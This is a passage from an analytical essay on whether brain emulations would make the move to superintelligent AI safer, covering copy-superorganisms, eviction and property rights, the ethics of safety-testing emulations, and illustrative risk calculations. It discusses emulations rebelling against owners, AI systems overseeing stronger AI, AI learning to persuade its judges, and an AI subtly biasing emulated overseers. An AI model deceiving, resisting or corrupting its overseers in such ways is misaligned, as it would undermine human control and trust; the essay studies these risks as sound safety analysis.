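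Market competition would then favor superorganisms. Suppose that ordinary emulated clerks each earn a dollar an hour, which is also what it costs to rent the hardware to run one. If a superorganism's clerks each earn $1.20, it can offer $1.10 for the hardware, and the ordinary clerks can no longer afford the hardware they need to exist. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

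The copies could coordinate without courts or contracts because regular resets would keep their aims the same. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker would destroy its enemy but lose 90% of its own population. That would horrify people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace its losses once it had more hardware.

Shulman concludes that, unless a global authority restrained competition, superorganisms would probably make up most of the emulation population. They would also make such an authority easier to create. Two countries that distrust each other could check treaty compliance with joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The authority might protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny, so he suggests choosing and cultivating benevolent people for the first emulations.

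Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that the copies doing one kind of work might well share values, but doubts that this agreement would extend very far. Evolution and human organisations both produce strong agreement on a small scale, as in a brain or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and reversing those changes could take a lot of work.

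Restarting everyone from one saved state would avoid this drift, but the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist, and the group would learn less from experience. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits while sacrificing less. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would begin with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

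Hanson makes a good case against a single worldwide superorganism. But biological people could be at risk long before one formed, if a few dozen superorganisms controlled most of the computing power and each cared mainly about its own aim. That aim need not be selfish, and a superorganism of dedicated nurses might be very good for humanity. But competition would reward superorganisms for being productive, whether or not they were kind.

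The argument also applies to AI built from scratch. Developers already start and delete copies of language models freely, without needing to find a model with the right view of personal identity. If that is as great an advantage as the argument implies, language models might outcompete even the most self-sacrificing emulations.

### Eviction and the law

Hanson's alternative depends on emulations accepting the end of their lives when their money runs out. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Shulman asked what would happen then. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice living in one of Google's server farms. When a new programming language arrives, copies of another programmer, Bob, learn it, and demand for the Alices collapses. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, so Google is about to evict them, which would kill them. Many other emulations know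 that the same will eventually happen to them.

Shulman doubted that the Alices would submit peacefully. He thought they might use politics or violence to take capital from its owners, who would include biological people. The owners could prevent this only if they had very reliable control over the emulations. But anyone with that much control could also use emulations to take over the world.

Hanson answered that people in poor societies have often accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also suggested ways to avoid revolts. Owners could fit hardware that disabled an emulation when her lease ended, replace workers gradually, and keep copies due for eviction apart. They could choose people who had not rebelled even in simulations, or make other copies of the same person the landlords. If necessary,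 they could promise every worker a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world.

Shulman agreed that such methods could work, which was part of his point. Hanson doubted that they would lead to a world dictatorship, since lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have peaceful work histories. But Hanson's historical examples are not very comforting, because people in poor societies also rebelled. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, for example, rose up in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti.

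Agreeing to the terms before being copied might not help much either. Suppose an engineer agrees at nine to make a copy who will work until five and then be deleted. At five, the copy remembers agreeing but is now the one who has to die. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, calls this a potentially huge source of conflict. The review also points out that a copy with only enough computing time for her task would have little opportunity to plan a rebellion.

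Hanson argues more broadly that emulations would respect humans' property because they would rely on the same laws themselves. In his Overcoming Bias post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he quotes his 1994 essay on uploads, where he asked why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. His answer was that they would have to organise it, some of their best friends are tall, and next week everyone else might turn on the blond people. He thinks retirees are safe for similar reasons, even though the rest of society could easily rob them.

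Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values* compares living among advanced robots to retiring in a foreign country, where a retiree needs the inhabitants to respect her savings but it hardly matters whether they share her opinions. In episode *48* of AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi makes a similar case for giving property rights to AI systems in general. He argues that AIs that came to depend on the property system would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans, partly because the AIs might be the next victims.

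*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins from a simple calculation. At first glance, powerful machines would take a person's property whenever

V − C > P,

where *V* is what the property is worth to them, *C* is the cost of stealing it, and *P* is the value of anything its owner might produce with it. Once machines can do every job better, *P* may be close to zero. Hanson and Assadi are in effect adding another cost, *D*, for the damage that the theft would do to a legal system the thieves need:

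V > P + C + D.

The outcome then depends entirely on *D*, which can be small when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. In the 1830s, Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery and the federal government drove the Cherokee out, yet the settlers still trusted their own land titles. Shulman claimed in the 2008 debate that most genocides of the previous century had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Biological people who lived on their investments among hard-pressed emulations could look like such a minority.

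Hanson offers part of an answer in his 1994 essay, which says that violence is more common between segregated groups. He recommends letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and warns against treating them as property. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, adds that people should make the difference between "them" and "us" less prominent. This advice agrees with the research on contact and shared identity, but it could be hard to follow if emulations lived at different speeds in different cities.

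The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks, because most workers expect to grow old and many have elderly parents, while an emulation would never expect to become biological. She might well expect to become obsolete, though, and if she had savings, she would want the law to protect people who no longer worked.

An Alice with no savings would have much less to lose. In Hanson's scenario, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, emulations' wages barely cover the cost of existing. If most emulations owned nothing, the property system would mainly protect other people from them. Hanson said owners might have to offer guaranteed retirement, but thought that societies able to avoid it would have a competitive advantage. Biological people would be wise to insist on it anyway. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of her working speed would need only about a thousandth of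 the processing, although perhaps just as much memory.

### When safety measures give cause for complaint

A promise of retirement would do little for an emulation whose owners had already treated her badly. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that making an AI safe could seriously wrong it if it has interests that count morally.

They illustrate this with Emma, an imaginary emulation built by a company called OpenMind. The company puts her in situations designed to tempt her to harm humanity. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It lets her believe that she has escaped, causes her stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, and tests whether she remains loyal after betrayal or bereavement. When she starts to think that humans should not dominate AI, it deletes the thought. After her copies have experienced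 a combined total of billions of years of testing, OpenMind puts her on sale.

Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and making an emulation work without fair pay or a vote. They say that a developer must avoid or justify each one, and they conclude that developers should delay making such minds until they can treat them properly. They do not claim that developers cannot meet this standard, and they do not recommend releasing untested systems.

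The argument is meant to apply even if there is only a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's. One of her final rounds of testing involves about ten billion years of experience, and 1% of that is still equivalent to testing people for 100 million years. OpenMind also could not make up for the testing by giving her pleasant experiences afterwards, just as a man who punches a colleague still wrongs her even if he once helped her get a raise.

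OpenMind makes Emma by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers, then running the result through millions of years of simulated experience to make it coherent. An accurate emulation of a single nurse would not need anyone to install her values, so she could avoid much of the brainwashing and suffering. But her makers would still want to watch, confine and deceive her, because they couldn't otherwise learn what she would do when she thought nobody was looking.

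The problem is especially serious for an emulated person because there would be little doubt about what she had lost. It is hard to say whether a language model minds being restarted, but the emulated nurse would remember having a vote, a salary and a front door she could lock. She would also have a strong claim to the same protection as other people, since her brain would work the way theirs do.

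Mistreatment could then make her dangerous even though the copy was accurate. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky listed "resentment of exploitation" among the human feelings that emulations would have. Erasing her memory of each test might not prevent resentment, because she could read about the tests later, and other emulations might resent the tests on her behalf. Her owners would presumably respond to signs of anger by supervising her more closely, which would give her another reason to be angry.

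One solution would be to copy docile people, which Bryan Caplan, an economist who debated Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), thought humans could do. Docile emulations might be less likely to rebel, but they would be only as safe as their owners. Editing emulations' brains to remove resentment would be no better, since the case for trusting them depends on leaving their motives alone.

Consent looks more promising. Bradley and Saad object that Emma could not agree in advance to the process that formed her mind, and that she could not give informed consent while OpenMind was deceiving her. The first objection is much weaker for a copy of one adult, who could discuss the tests with her family and a lawyer before the scan. The second does not rule out consent either, since patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo without being told, and a volunteer could similarly agree that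 some of her experiences would be staged. She would also need the right to withdraw that Bostrom suggested, and a guarantee that her makers would not delete her for using it.

### Memory, family and being human

An accurate emulation would start life with biological friends and relatives. An emulation of a mother would remember her daughter's first day at school and would presumably still love her. Such ties can survive a long separation. The World Bank estimates that migrants send more than $600 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries, much of it to their families.

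But migrants usually live at the same speed as the people they left behind. An emulated mother running at five times human speed would experience five years between her daughter's birthdays. At 1,000 times, the speed Hanson considers typical of a later emulation economy, she would experience about 19 years in a week, and a ten-minute phone call would take her almost seven days. She could slow down to talk, but each conversation would take her away from her work and from friends who ran at her usual speed.

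These ties would also protect only a few people. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans. If 300 people were copied and each had 50 close friends and relatives, emulations would have personal ties to about 15,000 people. Making more copies would not raise that number, since a million copies of one mother might all love the same daughter. Everyone else would have to rely on emulations' concern for strangers.

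That concern might last longer if emulations still saw themselves as human. They would have grown up with human languages, jokes and religions, and a woman who had spent 60 years as a human being would be unlikely to suddenly stop thinking of herself as one. But whether she could keep that identity would also depend on how other people treated her. When Hanson asked his students how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. A government that followed their advice would teach emulations that they belonged to a different group.

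AI built from scratch might have fewer interests that conflicted with ours, but it would have no earlier life among us. An emulation would have those conflicting interests, but also affection for the people she had known. That affection would probably be strongest at the beginning, when those people were still alive and she was not running much faster than they were. That would be the best time to settle what she could own, under what conditions others could switch her off, and how she could make complaints.

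## Whether emulations would make the later move to superintelligent AI safer

Even if emulations and biological people lived together peacefully, emulations would probably not be the last new kind of mind. Sooner or later, somebody would ask emulated engineers to build superintelligent AI from scratch. Bostrom calls this later change a second transition, and he bases his most general argument against wanting emulations first on it.

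As Eth restates the argument, a brain's architecture limits what an emulation can become, even after heavy editing, while engineers can redesign AI built from scratch as they like. The most advanced AI of that kind would therefore be more powerful than the most advanced emulation. If emulations came first, the world would have to survive their arrival and then that of the more powerful AI. If AI came first, the world might face only one dangerous transition, because an AI that turned out well could presumably manage the arrival of emulations, and if it turned out badly, their arrival would hardly matter.

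Eth accepts much of this, and even thinks the later shift would be much riskier than the shift to emulations. But he concludes that emulations should come first, because he expects them to make the later shift safer than if biological people faced it alone.

### Adding up two risks

Let *a* be the chance that the arrival of emulations leads to catastrophe, and *b* the chance that the second transition does, given that the world survived the first. The total risk when emulations come first is

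a + (1 − a)b.

If *c* is the risk when AI comes first, emulation-first is safer when

b < (c − a) / (1 − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 5% and *c* is 20%. Then *b* must be below 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8%, so emulations would have to make the arrival of superintelligent AI about a fifth less dangerous than it would have been without them. The table keeps *c* at 20% and varies *a*.

| Risk from the arrival of emulations (*a*) | Second-transition risk (*b*) must be below | Reduction in AI risk that emulations must bring |
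|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Any reduction |
| 1% | 19.2% | 4% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 71% |
| 20% | Impossible | – |

The answer also depends on how dangerous AI would be without emulations. With *a* at 5%, emulations need to cut the AI risk by only about 5% if *c* is 50%, but by about 82% if *c* is 6%. When the AI risk is already small, emulations can reduce it only slightly, and they add a risk of their own. This fits a conclusion that *Superintelligence 27* attributes to Bostrom, that promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who is pessimistic about people learning to control superintelligent AI.

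The formula leaves out the risk of catastrophe between the two transitions. Bostrom distinguishes step risk, which comes from a transition itself, from state risk, which builds up while the world stays in a dangerous situation. If the period between the transitions lasted ten years, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, the limit on *b* in the first example would fall from 15.8% to about 11.5%.

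It also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. An enhanced emulation whose values had become slightly distorted might create a future that was disappointing but still had people in it. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding extinction would count that as a partial success, and might prefer emulation-first even if it made some kind of catastrophe more likely.

### A smaller gap between overseers and AI

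Bostrom himself gives reasons why *b* might be lower than *c*. The second transition should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI arrived. They might also find the AI easier to control than humans would, because they would be closer to it in ability.

Salamon makes a related point about computers, quoting Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months ("Moore's Law of Mad Science"). Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so to them the computers would not seem to get faster. That would make it easier to keep track of experimental AI programs. An overseer running at 1,000 times human speed would have almost 17 hours to think for every minute a program ran.

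Extra time doesn't always make up for a difference in ability, though. A club chess player who takes a day over each move will still lose to a good program that takes a second. Unenhanced emulations could watch a superintelligent AI very closely and still not understand its plans. Enhanced emulations might understand more, but they might also need more oversight themselves. People would have less reason to trust their values, for the reasons Bostrom gave when he questioned the safety of enhancement.

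The gap would not shrink for biological people either. A transition that seemed long to fast emulations might be over within days for us. We would have to rely on the emulations to handle it well and to keep our interests in mind.

Eth suggests that emulations could also help teach AI what people value. Some methods have an AI learn from human feedback, and a fast emulation could provide more of it than a biological person can. The extra feedback looks less important now that developers train language models on large amounts of it, because more feedback of the same quality would not stop a system from learning to persuade its judges. More careful feedback might prevent that. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated mathematician could spend a month of her own time looking for a flaw in a proof and give the AI her verdict after about 43 minutes of real time.

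He also discusses proposals to connect an AI to a person's nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. A virtual brain would be much easier to connect than a living one, and an emulation might think fast enough to keep up with the AI. But the combined system would be only as good as the person in it, who would have more power than anyone has ever had.

### Four thousand years of safety research

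Developers in a race may neglect safety because a rival is close behind. Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and got emulations first. If the emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures.

That is 4,000 years of thinking, but physical experiments and outside computers would run no faster than before. If training a large system took three months, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as 250 years. In four years her team could complete 16 training runs one after another, the same number as a biological team. The emulations could plan each run far more carefully and test ideas on smaller systems in between, but those tests would also need computing power, and the emulations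 would already be using a lot of it.

The table shows how much of the lead remains. The last column assumes that a tenth of the work must run at ordinary speed, and uses the same formula as the earlier estimate of an emulated project's possible speed. Five times human speed is the sceptical memo's upper limit for early emulations, and a one-year lead is closer to what Hanson expected.

| Lead | Speed of emulations | Thinking time | Equivalent years of ordinary research |
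|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 times | 4,000 years | About 40 |
| 4 years | 5 times | 20 years | About 14 |
| 1 year | 1,000 times | 1,000 years | About 10 |
| 1 year | 5 times | 5 years | About 3.6 |

Even ten extra years of safety research could be extremely valuable. But the larger figures in the table bring a problem of their own, because the emulations would have to live through all that time. No research institute has ever stuck to one purpose for 4,000 years. If there were only one chance in 1,000 each year, by the emulations' own clock, that they would give up on caution or start fighting among themselves, the probability that they lasted the whole period would be

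0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%.

Over 20 years it would be about 98%. Restarting the researchers from saved copies would limit the drift, but each new copy would have to learn earlier copies' results from their notes.

The leader could also lose its lead through theft. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copied an emulated research team would need only computers to run it on. Salamon's argument therefore depends on the leader keeping its emulations secure and probably secret, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended publishing the technology. It would be hard to do both. A long lead that gives one group time to be careful also gives it a great deal of power over everyone else.

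### Faster safety research and faster AI

Salamon acknowledges that if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. So emulations would hasten the second transition while they prepared for it.

Suppose that at ordinary speed it would take ten years to build superintelligent AI and 30 years to learn how to make it safe. If emulations speed up both kinds of work tenfold, the dangerous AI still arrives first, in one year, and the safety methods arrive in three. To change the order, emulations must speed up safety research more than they speed up AI development.

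Emulations might make the later move to superintelligent AI safer if safety research consisted mostly of thinking, and AI development mostly of waiting for computers. Suppose that people would need 30 years to do the safety work and 10 years to develop the AI. If 5% of the safety work and 50% of the development work had to run at ordinary speed, emulations thinking 1,000 times faster than people would finish the safety work in about a year and a half and the AI in five years. It was easier to imagine safety research as mostly thinking when researchers hoped to make AI safe by proving theorems. Much of the safety research of 2026 involves training and testing large models, so it has to wait for the same computers as AI development. If half of each kind of work had to run at ordinary speed, the safety work would take 15 years and the AI would still take five.

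A project with a secure lead could wait to build the AI until the safety work was done. This option to wait is what makes Salamon's 4,000 years valuable, since speed alone would not help. Waiting would require patience from the emulations and from whoever owns their computers. Salamon thinks emulations might have it, because beings who could live indefinitely would have more to lose and might take a longer view. They would also have seen one radical change in technology already, and so might take the next more seriously. But the first volunteers would be people willing to have their brains sliced up in an untested procedure, so they may not be especially cautious, though any who were already dying would be risking less.

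### Who would build the AI

Eth's simplest argument does not depend on most of these calculations. He asks whether a team of emulations copied from unusually intelligent and ethical people could create safe AI. He answers "possibly", and adds that if such a team could not do it, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

As a comparison between two teams, this is persuasive. An accurate emulation of a good safety researcher would know everything the researcher knew, and she could think faster and make copies of herself. But *b* is the risk to a whole world in which emulations exist, and the careful team might not be the one that builds the AI. Suppose that there would be a 5% risk of catastrophe if the careful team finished first and a 40% risk if a careless rival did. If *q* is the chance that the careful team finishes first, then

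b = 0.05q + 0.40(1 − q).

*b* stays below the 15.8% in the first example only if *q* is more than about 69%. Emulations would make the careful team better at its work, but they could do the same for the rival.

Eth draws on Hanson's *The Age of Em* to describe what a wider population of emulations might be like. Hanson expects most of them to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. He also sees at least weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding, better at coordinating and more concerned with preparing for disasters. These traits would help make the move to superintelligent AI safer, but Hanson's emulations would have them largely because a fiercely competitive economy had selected for them. Eth concedes that the same competition could lead firms to skip safeguards they felt they couldn't afford.

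Eth is more hopeful about a well-coordinated group of emulations drawn from many cultures, who could cautiously improve themselves and work out together what the AI should aim at. He compares the result to Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". But the group would have to keep its values through every improvement, and it would be deciding for billions of biological people who had not had the same improvements.

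Emulations might also build the wrong kind of AI. Eth admits that a working emulation could make it easier to develop neuromorphic AI, the kind at the bottom of his J-curve. An engineer could remove parts of an emulated brain one at a time and keep whatever still did useful work. Eth replies that intelligent emulations might see the danger and avoid it, and that fast thinkers would lose less by waiting for a safer design. The careful team seems more likely to show this restraint than its rivals.

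The argument for *b* being lower than *c* is strongest if one cautious group has a secure lead and emulations it can trust, and much weaker if many competing firms can buy emulations. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom thought emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear once he included the second transition.

### If capable AI comes first

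All of this assumes that emulations arrive in a world without advanced AI. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write that many of the largest AI organisations have human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade. Their report is about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

If that step is separate, the AI-first world has two transitions as well. Let *h* be the risk from the arrival of human-level AI and *s* the risk from the later move to superintelligence. Then

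c = h + (1 − h)s,

which has the same form as the sum for emulations. Bostrom's contrast between two transitions and one works best if AI passes from human level to superintelligence so quickly that people experience a single event. The gradual progress of recent years makes that less certain, although the last part could still be fast.

In such a world, AI systems of roughly human ability could do the jobs that Salamon and Eth wanted emulations to do. They could watch more powerful systems, narrow the gap between those systems and their overseers, and do years of safety research in months. They would also be far cheaper and more numerous than emulations. An accurate emulation's remaining advantage would be that people had better reason to trust her motives, which matters a great deal in an overseer.

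Because capable AI already exists, nobody can now choose between the original sums for emulation-first and AI-first. People have already taken on some of the risk in *c*, and building emulations would not remove it. The remaining choice is whether to add emulations to a world that has such AI. Suppose that the remaining risk from AI is 20%, that emulations would reduce it to 15% if they arrived in time, and that there is a 5% chance they would. On average, they would then reduce the risk by

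0.05 × (20 − 15) = 0.25 percentage points.

If the effort to build emulations added more risk than that, for instance by helping someone develop neuromorphic AI, it would do more harm than good. These figures are invented too, but they show how much the case depends on timing. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, presumably because extra effort could then change which came first. As of late 2026, they look decades apart, unless AI speeds up emulation research.

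Late emulations would also lose some of the advantages that were supposed to make the second transition safer. Wiley reports that Koene opened the 2019 workshop by asking whether emulation would help humanity keep pace with AI or add to the danger. Emulations that came first would set that pace, but later ones would be slower and fewer than AI systems and would have to catch up while those systems kept improving.

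Salamon considered a route in which a partly controlled AI system would help people make emulations, which would then help design more advanced AI. This now looks like the most plausible way for emulations to arrive before superintelligence, but only if AI development stopped or slowed for long enough, as in the memo's hypothetical moratorium.

People who took this route would have to trust the AI that built the emulations. It would trace billions of neurons and fit the equations for each type, and no human could check more than a tiny fraction of its work. If it had bad motives, it might make an emulated overseer slightly more trusting of machines, or slightly less curious about them. The overseer's makers could test her against records of the original person that they had kept from the AI, and could use separately developed AI systems to check one another's modelling. They would need to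 run these checks before letting her judge whether the next AI was safe.
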